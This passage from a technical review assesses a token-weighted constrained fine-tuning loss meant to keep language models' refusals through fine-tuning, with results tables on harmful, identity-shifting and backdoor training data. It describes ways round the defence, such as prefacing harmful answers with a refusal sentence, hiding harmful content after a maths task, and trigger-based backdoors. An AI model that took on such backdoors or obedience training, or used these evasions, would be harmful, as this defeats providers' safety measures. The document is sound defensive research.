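They did compare their schedule with three uniform ones, which use the same β at every position, by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on six datasets. The harmful examples are 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The identity-shifting data trains the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to open every answer with an affirmative phrase. The backdoor data pairs 100 harmful requests with refusals, and another 100 that contain a secret trigger phrase with harmful answers. The other three datasets are harmless: conversation summaries (SAMSum), database queries (SQL Create Context) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Utility is the accuracy of the final answer for mathematics, and ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with a reference answer, for summaries and queries.

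| Training data and measure (%) | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Uniform 0.1 | Uniform 0.5 | Uniform 2 | Published schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples: ASR | 1.5 | 88.9 | 86.2 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting: ASR | 0 | 79.5 | 41.6 | 17.1 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor: ASR without trigger | 1.5 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Backdoor: ASR with trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 74.4 | 24.3 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
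| Summaries: ASR | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Summaries: utility | 25.5 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
| Queries: ASR | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Queries: utility | 14.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics: ASR | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics: utility | 25.5 | 41.7 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 | 37.4 |

The most informative comparison is between uniform 0.1 and the published schedule, which differ only at the first five tokens. Strengthening the constraint there cuts the ASR after training on harmful examples from 86.2% to 4.6%, and the ASR on triggered backdoor requests from 74.4% to 10.9%. It also lowers mathematics accuracy by 2 points and the summary score by 1.6 points. This is strong evidence that, for this model and these datasets, harmful fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing the opening tokens.

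A uniform β_t of 0.1 offers almost no protection. Qi and colleagues used warm-up with the constrained loss but not in the standard runs shown here, so standard fine-tuning with warm-up is a fairer baseline. It gave an ASR of 89.4% on harmful examples, 44.8% on identity shifting and 80.5% on triggered backdoor requests, only 3 to 6 points above uniform 0.1. On summaries and queries, it gave 3.8% and 3.3%, about the same as uniform 0.1. The low ASRs in the harmless rows therefore provide little evidence about the choice of β_t.

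A uniform strength of 0.5 matches the published schedule at the first token, but is weaker at tokens 2 to 5 and stronger at all later tokens. Even so, its ASR is higher on harmful examples, identity shifting and triggered backdoor requests, and practically equal on backdoor requests without the trigger. The published schedule's stronger constraint on tokens 2 to 5 therefore more than makes up for its weaker constraint on later tokens. Qi and colleagues add that uniform 0.5 has worse utility, but almost all of the difference is in mathematics, where it scores 2.6 points lower. It scores 0.3 points lower on summaries and 0.1 points higher on queries.

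The 7.2% for harmful examples is also surprisingly low. Standard fine-tuning removed most refusals within six steps, so even if the loss slows this fourfold, a run of about fifty steps should be long enough to remove them, even with ten steps of warm-up. The optimiser may explain the low figure, since large early gradients keep its later steps small, but nobody has tested this. Whatever the cause, a provider can't work out which strength is enough from the gradient weight formula alone.

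A uniform β of 2 is the safest setting on all four attack measures, but it lowers mathematics accuracy to 2.1%, far below the 25.5% that the model scored before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning under this strong constraint therefore makes the model worse at mathematics rather than leaving it unchanged. Qi and colleagues offer no explanation. The model may learn the new format only partly. At β = 2, the probability of an unlikely token rises somewhat and then stops rising, which could leave the model mixing its own way of writing a solution with that of the examples. A single error can make the result of a long calculation wrong, whereas ROUGE-1 gives partial credit for an imperfect summary or query.

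Uniform 2 is stricter than the published schedule at both the first token and the tokens after the fifth, so this comparison can't show which of the two causes the damage. It also can't show which of them accounts for the harm that remains under the published schedule, such as the 10.9% on triggered backdoor requests. Raising the constraint strength for one of the two at a time would separate their effects.

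Qi and colleagues compared strengths only on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They report no results for schedules that decline gradually or that use a value between 0.5 and 2 at tokens 2 to 5. They also don't report whether they chose their schedule before seeing these test results. If they tuned it on the same benchmark, its lead over nearby alternatives may be somewhat inflated, but the contrast with uniform 0.1 is far too large for that to matter.

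### Why five tokens?

Qi and colleagues never varied the number of strongly constrained tokens, but their experiments with forced harmful openings give some idea of how many might be needed. The ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat was 42.1% after five harmful tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. Most of the rise comes with the first five tokens, but the next five still add more than 9 points. Strongly constraining ten tokens might therefore protect the model somewhat better, but also reduce task performance further.

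They did vary a similar length in their other method, which trains the model to refuse after a harmful beginning. When the beginnings in training had at most five tokens, the attack success rate was 3.0% after five forced tokens, 8.8% after ten and 30.6% after twenty, so protection extended somewhat past the trained length and then faded. When the beginnings had up to 100 tokens, the rate stayed between 2.8% and 3.4% over the same range. The constrained loss works differently, so these numbers don't apply to it, but they show that a length of five can make a real difference to the result.

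Five tokens may be too few even for some English refusals, though no published run of the constrained loss tests this. "I apologize, but I cannot" takes at least six tokens, counting the comma, so its last word falls outside the strongly constrained part. The ending matters, since the whole phrase made the Llama base model much safer than "I apologize" alone did.

Word order could cause more trouble in other languages. In German, "I can help you with that" is "Ich kann Ihnen dabei helfen", and the refusal is "Ich kann Ihnen dabei nicht helfen". The two sentences share their first four words and differ at the fifth, where the refusal has "nicht" ("not"). If the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits any of the earlier words, "nicht" moves to the sixth position or later, where the constraint is twenty times weaker.

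Tokenizers split some languages much more finely than others. Llama-2's vocabulary is mostly English, and its tokenizer breaks a Chinese character that isn't in the vocabulary into three tokens, one for each byte of its UTF-8 encoding, so five tokens can cover fewer than two characters. Within English, the choice of tokenizer may matter less, since the same schedule gave low attack success rates on both Llama-2 and Gemma, whose vocabulary is about eight times larger.

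How well the schedule fits also depends on the style of a model's answers. Some models acknowledge the user's situation before declining, and others answer the harmless part of a request and refuse the rest. The schedule fits worst for models that reason in writing before they answer, if the training examples include that reasoning. Their first five tokens may be only a marker and the start of a sentence about what the user wants, while the decision to refuse comes much later.

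A customer can also add a long, safe-sounding sentence to the start of every harmful answer, so that the harmful text begins after the five strongly constrained positions. If the loss strongly constrained a larger fixed number of positions, the customer would only need a longer sentence.

### Choosing the strengths for a new model

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* criticises Qi and colleagues for giving no guidance on how to select or tune β_t for models other than the two they tested. The criticism is fair, because neither version of their paper contains a procedure and the released commands repeat the published values. The critics also suspect that the method works well only with careful tuning for each model. They took as confirmation their finding that it protected Llama-2-7B-Chat much better than the newer and smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. But they report no other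 values of β_t on either model, so the result shows only that the published schedule works less well on some models. Better values might fix this, or the method itself might suit those models less.

There is reason to expect that models need different strengths, because the loss protects uncertain refusals less than firm ones. The table uses the simplified estimate to show how many steps the probability of a compliant first word takes to rise to 0.5, as a multiple of the steps it takes with cross-entropy.

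| Starting probability | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.9 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

At a starting probability of 0.1, even the strongest value in the published schedule delays learning only about fourfold. Refusals seem less reliable in some newer models. Before any fine-tuning, the GPT-4o judge in *Shape it Up!* rated 97.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to HEx-PHI as safe, against 75.5% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 61.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures describe whole responses, not the probabilities of opening tokens, and a lower rate could come from a model that firmly refuses some requests and always answers others. They are still consistent with a schedule chosen for Llama-2 being too weak for other models.

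Qi and colleagues used the same β_t for both models but trained Llama-2 at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and Gemma at 5 × 10⁻⁶. A lower rate makes the first, nearly unconstrained steps smaller, which also helps keep the model close to its original state. The schedule's success on both models therefore doesn't show that it would work on a third model at an arbitrary learning rate.

A provider could set the strengths automatically by measuring how far the aligned model differs from its base version at each position, in the provider's own languages and answer formats, and making β_t larger where the difference is larger. Qi and colleagues didn't try this. It requires access to the base model, and a large difference doesn't always mean that a position matters for safety. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* applies a similar comparison to individual tokens, with stronger constraints on those most relevant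 to safety. The method in *Shape it Up!* replaces the schedule with weights from a guardrail model, a separate classifier that judges whether a text is safe, but it still has an overall penalty strength to tune. Across the four values the researchers tried, the share of safe responses on HEx-PHI ranged from 71.2% to 85.5%.

The provider could also choose the strengths by trial and error, which may take less computation than it seems. Four candidate values for each of the three strengths, combined with four protected lengths, make 256 schedules. Training on 100 harmful examples takes about fifty steps, so testing every schedule would take roughly 13,000 steps. The provider could then discard the unsafe schedules and run the longer task training, which took more than 600 steps for summaries or queries, only on the rest. This would find strengths that resist the harmful data in the test, but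 a customer who knew or guessed the schedule could still write data to get around it.

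## How well does the loss resist harmful training data?

Qi and colleagues tested the published schedule on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT with the same three harmful datasets they used to compare strengths: the harmful examples, the identity-shifting data and the backdoor data with its secret trigger phrase. They trained for 25 passes over each of the first two datasets, which contain 100 examples each.

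Each fine-tuned model then answered the 330 requests in HEx-PHI. GPT-4-Turbo scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted towards the ASR. The figures below are averages over three rounds.

| ASR (%) | Llama-2: original | Llama-2: standard | Llama-2: constrained | Gemma: original | Gemma: standard | Gemma: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
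| Identity shifting | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 | 0 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Backdoor, without trigger | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Under the constrained loss, the harmful examples and the backdoor had almost no effect on Gemma, whose ASR stayed within 0.1 points of its original level. Llama-2 kept most of its refusals, but at an ASR of 4.6%, about 15 of the 330 requests got a fully harmful answer, compared with about 5 before fine-tuning and 293 after standard fine-tuning. The triggered backdoor did the most damage to Llama-2, and its result varied the most, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points over the three rounds.

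Identity shifting was the only attack that clearly succeeded on both models. An aligned model already begins many ordinary answers with the kind of willing phrase that this data teaches, so the gradient weight stays fairly high. This may explain the remaining 8 to 9%, although nobody has measured the weights during these runs.

The backdoor results also show why a provider can't rely on testing the model after training. Standard fine-tuning left Gemma with an ASR of 2.0% without the trigger and 82.3% with it, so a provider who doesn't know the trigger would measure only the 2.0%. The constrained loss weakens the backdoor during training and doesn't require the provider to know the trigger.

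These low figures depend partly on the warm-up used in the constrained runs. Without it, the ASR on Llama-2 was 29.1% for harmful examples and 69.6% for identity shifting, but only 9.7% for the triggered backdoor. The figures also count only one attempt at each request. When Qi and colleagues sampled many answers under different settings and kept the most harmful, even the original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests. They report no such test for models trained with the constrained loss, but a persistent user would probably get harmful answers from these models to more than 4.6% of requests.

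### Adding training that makes refusals deeper

Qi and colleagues also combined the loss with their other method, which trains a model to refuse even after a harmful beginning. They repeated the attacks on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had received this training.

With standard fine-tuning and warm-up, the extra training lowered the ASR on harmful examples from 89.4% to 51.5%, but the triggered backdoor still succeeded 83.6% of the time. With the constrained loss, the model given the extra training had an ASR of 5.2% on harmful examples (4.6% for the ordinary model), 3.0% on identity shifting (8.1%) and 12.7% on triggered backdoor requests (10.9%).

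Qi and colleagues concluded that the combination was not consistently better. The improvement on identity shifting looks real, but the two increases are about the size of the variation between rounds, so the extra training probably makes little difference to the other attacks. The tests leave out forced harmful openings, where the extra training should help most.

### Repeating the test on Llama-2

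Two other groups have repeated the test with 100 harmful examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat, also using HEx-PHI. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was safe. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4-Turbo with the original judging instructions. Most of its runs trained all the model's weights, but some used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

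| Run on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Standard: ASR (%) | Constrained: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with warm-up | 89.4 | 4.6 |
| Original, without warm-up | 88.9 | 29.1 |
| 2026 re-run, with warm-up | 87.3 | 6.1 |
| 2026 re-run, without warm-up | 87.8 | 25.2 |
| 2026 re-run, LoRA | 76.3 | 4.6 |
| 2025 re-run | 87.3 | 13.3 |

The 2026 figures closely match the original ones, both with and without warm-up, which is good evidence that the original result is sound for this model. The text of the 2026 paper says that warm-up makes the constrained loss less safe, but its figures show the opposite. An and colleagues left warm-up out of most of their experiments to approximate the worst an attacker could do. But a provider that runs the training can turn warm-up on, so their main figures probably understate what the loss can achieve.

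The LoRA result matches the original 4.6%, apparently without warm-up. LoRA's added weights start with no effect on the model's output, so the first steps may change the model only a little, which would partly substitute for a warm-up. Standard fine-tuning also did less damage with LoRA, so part of the low ASR may reflect slower learning.

The 13.3% in *Shape it Up!* is harder to explain. The first-token strength of 0.2 printed in the paper could explain some of the difference, if the researchers used it. Their general settings include a warm-up of 3% of the run, compared with about a fifth in the original test, although they also say they used each method's own settings. The choice of judge probably explains only part of the difference. GPT-4o rated 2.7% of the model's responses as unsafe before fine-tuning and 87.3% after standard fine-tuning, close to the 1.5% and 88.9% in the original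 study. The judges' ratings could still differ more on partly harmful answers, which a half-protected model may produce more often.

### A smaller model and mixed data

The same researchers found much weaker protection with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o rated 75.5% of this model's responses as safe on HEx-PHI and 90.2% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of responses rated safe after fine-tuning on five kinds of data.

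| Training data | HEx-PHI: standard | HEx-PHI: constrained | AdvBench: standard | AdvBench: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 4.9% | 35.8% | 3.3% | 51.5% |
| Harmful examples plus safe data | 46.4% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 98.9% |
| Mathematics, 5% harmful | 5.2% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Mathematics, harmful and safe data, 9:1:1 | 73.9% | 44.6% | 89.5% | 77.5% |
| Harmful answers after a refusal sentence | 4.6% | 5.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

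On purely harmful data, the loss preserved about half of the model's safety. It did better than the other existing defences in that test, except for using a guardrail model to remove harmful examples before training, which kept 79.2% of AdvBench responses safe. When the loss was combined with safe examples, meaning harmful requests paired with safe answers, the constrained model was safer than the original on both sets of requests.

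The protection disappeared when mathematics problems made up most of the data. With 5% harmful examples, only 1.0% of AdvBench responses were safe, slightly fewer than after standard fine-tuning. When safe data was added, standard fine-tuning again gave the safer model. Something besides the harmful examples may have gone wrong in these runs, because the model's mathematics accuracy and general knowledge fell well below those of the model given standard fine-tuning. A loss that kept the model near its starting point should have preserved its general knowledge. The learning rate is one possible cause. The released code for the constrained loss uses 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-2, four times the rate that *Shape it Up!* lists for its experiments in general. If the researchers used the higher rate on this much smaller model, the first, nearly unconstrained steps could have done lasting damage.

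### Four newer models with 10% harmful data

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* also mixed harmful examples into ordinary tasks, but found some protection on all four models it tested. Each training set contained 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful examples from AdvBench. The researchers made three passes over the data with LoRA and used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guardrail model from Meta, as the judge. They took test requests from the StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and HarmBench benchmarks. Each cell gives the ASR after standard fine-tuning, then after constrained fine-tuning.

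| Model and task | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 71.3% → 10.9% | 52.5% → 30.5% | 94.5% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 81.5% → 61.3% | 51.0% → 38.4% | 87.0% → 78.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 63.3% → 13.1% | 46.0% → 19.0% | 77.0% → 34.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 89.5% → 26.5% | 53.0% → 18.5% | 86.0% → 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 92.7% → 15.9% | 53.5% → 18.5% | 95.0% → 45.5% |
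| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 83.7% → 16.9% | 52.0% → 20.0% | 95.0% → 45.5% |

The loss lowered the ASR in every case, but it often remained too high for a provider to accept. It also varied greatly with the choice of test requests. After the mathematics run, the same Qwen model gave harmful answers to 10.9% of StrongREJECT requests and 80.0% of HarmBench requests. The StrongREJECT figure alone would suggest that the defence had largely worked. The researchers don't explain the gap.

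The proportion of harmful data mattered much less. On news topics, halving it from 10% to 5% lowered the constrained model's ASR only from 16.9% to 12.5% on StrongREJECT and from 45.5% to 42.0% on HarmBench. A customer could therefore do most of this damage with a file in which only 5% of the examples are harmful.

### Longer training on harmful data

An and colleagues trained two newer models on the 100 harmful examples alone. On HEx-PHI, the ASR with the constrained loss was 21.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10.1% for Gemma-3-4B-IT, compared with 95.1% and 91.5% after standard fine-tuning. These runs made only three passes over the data (about six steps), while the Llama-2 runs made 25 passes. A longer run would probably have raised the Qwen model's ASR further.

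Their runs on BeaverTails, a much larger collection of harmful questions and answers, support this. They fine-tuned the models on the unsafe examples from its 30,000-item version and tested them on 700 separate requests. The constrained loss lowered the ASR from 62.5% to 37.8% on Llama-2, from 64.5% to 47.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 63.6% to 46.4% on Qwen2.5-7B. It protected Llama-2 much less well than it had against the 100 harmful examples, even though Qi and colleagues had chosen the schedule for that model.

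The loss slows learning but doesn't stop it, so more training should weaken the protection. These results fit that prediction but don't prove it, because BeaverTails also differs in content, and its answers may open with tokens that are less improbable under the original model. Testing the same model at intervals during one long run would show how quickly the protection fades.

### Harmful text after the first five tokens

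The constrained loss protects least when the harmful part of an answer starts late. *Shape it Up!* tested this by putting a refusal sentence, beginning "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", before each harmful answer in the training data. After training, the model wrote the refusal and then answered anyway. The loss offered practically no protection, as the last row of the table for Llama-3.2-1B shows.

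This result also qualifies an assumption behind the loss, that responses opening with a refusal usually continue as refusals. The evidence for that assumption came from models that had not been trained to do otherwise, and fine-tuning can break the pattern.

An and colleagues hid harmful content differently. Each training prompt contained an ordinary question followed by a harmful one, and the response answered both in order. The harmful answer therefore began only after a whole mathematics solution or conversation summary.

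| Ordinary task in the training examples | Llama-2-7B: standard → constrained | Qwen2.5-7B: standard → constrained | Gemma-3-4B: standard → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 42.2% → 20.3% | 81.2% → 51.8% | 91.5% → 51.8% |
| Summaries | 77.2% → 74.7% | 83.3% → 74.1% | 90.0% → 82.7% |

The constrained loss made little difference when the harmful content was hidden in summary examples, but it helped more with mathematics examples. The reason is unclear, because the harmful answers came after the fifth token in both cases. When An and colleagues hid harmful content in only 1% of the mathematics examples, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 31.8% with standard fine-tuning and 27.2% with the constrained loss.

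They also turned the method into a backdoor by adding training examples in which the model refuses harmful requests that appear on their own. The trained models then refused such requests almost every time, but often complied when a mathematics question came first. With harmful content from the original 100 examples, the constrained loss lowered the ASR with this trigger from 85.5% to 67.6% on Llama-2 and from 91.2% to 80.8% on Gemma-3-4B. In the original backdoor test, where the harmful answer started at the first token, the ASR on Llama-2 fell to 10.9%.

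### How far are the figures comparable?

The studies count harm differently. The original tests counted an answer with a score of 4 as safe, although that is one step below the maximum. A judge that only labels answers safe or unsafe might label some of those answers unsafe, which would raise the ASR for the same model. Counting these answers as safe may favour the constrained loss in particular if a partly protected model tends to give incomplete or hesitant answers. Qi and colleagues don't report a breakdown of the lower scores, so the size of this effect is unknown.

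In *Shape it Up!*, the guardrail model Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled 18% of the answers in an entirely harmful dataset as safe. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* uses the same model to measure ASR, so its figures may be too low. When that paper also scored the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a second judge, Beaver-Dam-7B, the ASR rose from 3.0% to 11.0% on JailbreakBench but fell from 9.5% to 5.0% on HarmBench. No single correction can therefore convert one judge's figures into another's.

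The JailbreakBench ASRs may also understate the danger. The benchmark has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. After standard fine-tuning, the ASR on it stayed between 46% and 54% in every run, while the ASR on HarmBench reached 77% to 95%. This suggests that the researchers included the harmless requests in the total. If they did, an ASR of 20% means that the model complied with roughly 40% of the harmful requests.

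A fairer comparison uses the original model and standard fine-tuning as the two ends of a scale, both scored by the same judge:

share of damage prevented = (standard ASR − constrained ASR) / (standard ASR − original ASR).

A value of 100% means the model is as safe as it was before fine-tuning, and 0% means the loss is no better than standard fine-tuning.

| Model and training data | Test requests | Share of damage prevented |
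|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B, harmful examples | HEx-PHI | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful examples (original) | HEx-PHI | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful examples (2025 re-run) | HEx-PHI | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful examples | HEx-PHI | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics, 5% harmful | HEx-PHI | none |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics, 10% harmful | HarmBench | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics, 10% harmful | HarmBench | 51% |
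| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, 10% harmful | HarmBench | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, 10% harmful | HarmBench | 11% |

This corrects for some of a judge's general leniency or strictness, but not for differences between sets of requests. On StrongREJECT, for example, the share for Qwen2.5-7B would be 87% instead of 17%. Even so, the spread is far too wide to come from the judges alone.

### What may account for the spread

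The results depend on the model. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* used the same mathematics data, training method and judge for all four models, yet the StrongREJECT ASR ranged from 10.9% to 61.3%. Size doesn't explain this, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama did much better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

The results don't show a simple link between how firmly a model refuses before fine-tuning and how well the loss protects it, though firmer refusals should in theory make the loss more effective. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 8.0% for Llama-3.2-1B, yet it lost far more of its safety. On HEx-PHI, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B was less safe than Llama-3.2-1B even before fine-tuning. A model's overall refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the loss will protect it. The probabilities of its opening tokens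 might be a better guide, but none of these studies reports them.

An unsuitable β_t could also produce these differences between models. None of the three groups reports tuning β_t for the models they tested, so their results show how well the loss works when a provider doesn't adjust it.

The original harmful-example runs were also much shorter, at about fifty steps of 64 examples, whereas those in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* took about 7,500 steps of two examples. The loss relies on reducing the gradient, and AdamW can cancel much of that reduction in a run that long. Ordinary examples may also weaken refusals indirectly, because they change the same weights.

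But mixed data doesn't always defeat the loss. On Llama-3.2-1B, *Shape it Up!* found no protection with mathematics data and 5% harmful examples, while *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* found substantial protection with 10%. The model and the task were the same, so the difference must come from the training settings, the harmful examples or the evaluation. LoRA is a strong candidate, since it also gave a much lower ASR than full fine-tuning in the Llama-2 runs of An and colleagues. A lenient judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama Guard still measured an ASR of 63% to 77% after standard fine-tuning. Running LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data, with the same judge, would largely show whether LoRA is the cause.

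Researchers have tested the loss on few models, and most of the evidence comes from the oldest, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023. The original study used it, as did both re-runs of the harmful-example test and *LookAhead Tuning* (2025), which included the loss as a baseline. Gemma-1.1-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B all date from 2024, and the newest model, Gemma-3-4B, dates from March 2025. All the models tested have about nine billion parameters or fewer, and none is a reasoning model that works through a request in writing before it answers.

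## Does harmless fine-tuning need the constraint to stay safe?

Most customers who fine-tune a model have no harmful purpose, but ordinary task data can also weaken its refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on conversation summaries, the attack success rate was 23.4% with standard fine-tuning and 3.2% with the constrained loss. Nearly all of this protection came from the warm-up that accompanied the constrained loss, so the result is not strong evidence that the loss itself prevents accidental damage.

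### How harmless data weakens refusals

A summary in the training data starts directly, for example with "Anna will bring the cake", instead of the model's usual "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The model gives "Anna" a low probability as the first word, so the cross-entropy gradient there is large. Later words are easier to predict from the conversation and contribute less to the gradient. Qi and colleagues measured the gradient at each position on the summaries and queries and found it was much larger at the first few tokens, as it was on harmful data.

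They suggest that the model then overgeneralises. The fine-tuning only needs to teach it to omit the preamble from summaries, but the same weights also determine how it responds to a harmful request. An update that makes "Sure" less likely at the start of a summary may also make "I cannot" less likely at the start of its response to such a request.

The damage also happens very early, when these gradients are largest:

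| Training data | ASR before | ASR after 10 steps | ASR after more than 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Summaries | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |

The first ten steps, less than 2% of the run, caused almost 90% of the total rise. The final figures differ slightly from the 15.4% and 23.4% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Qi and colleagues attribute the damage to excessively large steps at the opening tokens. But AdamW rescales gradients by their recent size, so the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move in the first steps. The large gradients at the opening tokens probably affect the direction of those steps more than their size, because they dominate the combined gradient of all tokens. The timing of the damage is also only indirect evidence, since a model tends to change fastest at the start of training whichever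 tokens are responsible.

### Separating the loss from the warm-up

The main comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the warm-up, because only the constrained runs used the ten-step warm-up. Qi and colleagues therefore tested each with and without the other on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the ASR after training.

| Training data | Standard | Standard, with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, with warm-up |
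|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Backdoor, without trigger | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.9% |

On summaries, warm-up alone lowered the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constrained loss alone lowered it only to 23.1%. Using both gave 3.2%, which is not clearly better than warm-up alone, given a standard deviation of 0.8 points between rounds. Warm-up also left the summary score essentially unchanged, so on this dataset a provider could have gotten nearly all the protection by using warm-up with the ordinary loss.

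On harmful examples, warm-up alone did nothing. The constrained loss was essential there, and warm-up made it much more effective.

The difference probably arises because harmless data doesn't directly train the model to comply with harmful requests. Ten steps of warm-up move the weights about as far as five or six steps at the full rate, so warm-up would delay the damage by only about five steps if it simply built up with training. But the ASR on summaries was still 3.8% after more than 600 steps. Smaller first steps apparently let the model learn the new openings without disturbing its refusals much. Once it has learned them, the gradients from those openings shrink. Harmful examples keep raising the probability of compliance until the model complies, so a short delay makes no difference.

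For SQL queries, however, either warm-up or the constrained loss was enough on its own to keep the model safe. It isn't clear why the loss alone protected the model on queries but not on summaries. Queries tend to start with the same word, "SELECT", so its probability may rise quickly in every example and reduce the gradient weight within a few steps. Summaries start in more varied ways, often with a speaker's name, so the weight may fall more slowly, though nobody has measured the weights in these runs.

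Identity shifting needed both the warm-up and the constrained loss. Its examples contain only harmless instructions, like ordinary task data, but they teach obedience, as an attack would. Warm-up alone lowered the attack success rate by 35 points and the loss alone by 10, but together they lowered it by 71, because the warm-up restrains only the first training steps and the loss only the later ones. For the triggered backdoor, by contrast, the loss accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

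A run without any warm-up also doesn't represent ordinary practice well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 3 to 10% of all steps as the typical warm-up for fine-tuning, which is 18 to 60 steps in a run of 600. A customer who followed this advice would use a longer warm-up than the one in these tests. The 23.4% therefore shows what careless settings can do, but it is weak evidence of how much damage harmless fine-tuning usually causes.

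The starting model also matters. Qi and colleagues repeated these runs on the version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained to refuse even after a harmful beginning. With the standard loss and no warm-up, its ASR was 2.1% on summaries, 3.8% on queries and 0.9% on mathematics. The extra training gave limited protection against fine-tuning on harmful examples, but it prevented most of the safety loss from harmless fine-tuning. Part of this benefit may come from more practice at refusing, since half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals without a harmful beginning.

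### Showing the model the start of the answer

If the damage comes from learning new opening tokens, a provider could also prevent it by leaving less to learn there. *LookAhead Tuning* does this by changing the training data and keeping the standard loss. It has two variants:

- The "real" variant adds "The answer begins with:" to each training prompt, followed by the first six tokens of the answer. The answer itself stays the same.
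- The "virtual" variant adds the same words followed by a fixed phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", and puts that phrase at the start of the training answer too.

In both variants, the model can copy the opening from the prompt, so it gives those tokens a high probability from the start and their gradients are small. In the virtual variant, the real answer begins after the fixed phrase, so the model learns the task at later positions. After training, users send prompts without the added words.

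The researchers tested both variants on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using mathematics and summarization data. The table shows the safe rate, the percentage of HEx-PHI requests for which GPT-4 scored the response below 5. The columns marked "forced" give the safe rate when the response had to begin with three tokens of a harmful answer.

| Method | Mathematics | Mathematics, forced | Summaries | Summaries, forced |
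|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 99.4 | 90.3 | 99.4 | 90.3 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 96.7 | 47.0 | 69.1 | 30.6 |
| Constrained loss | 98.8 | 50.3 | 69.7 | 36.1 |
| Self-distillation | 96.1 | 61.2 | 92.7 | 52.7 |
| Real preview | 98.5 | 60.6 | 94.9 | 49.4 |
| Virtual preview | 99.4 | 62.4 | 96.7 | 56.7 |

On summaries, both previews prevented most of the damage and reduced task performance only slightly. Self-distillation, in which the model first rewrites the training answers in its own words, was nearly as safe, but the model learned the summary task much less well.

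These results support the opening-token explanation better than the warm-up results do, because warm-up slows learning at every position, while a preview reduces it mainly at the start. On harmful answers, KL divergence from the original model was much lower with the previews than with the other methods over the first four tokens, but similar over the next four. Replacing the fixed phrase with a meaningless string of letters made the results only slightly worse, which suggests that the phrase works mostly by occupying the opening positions.

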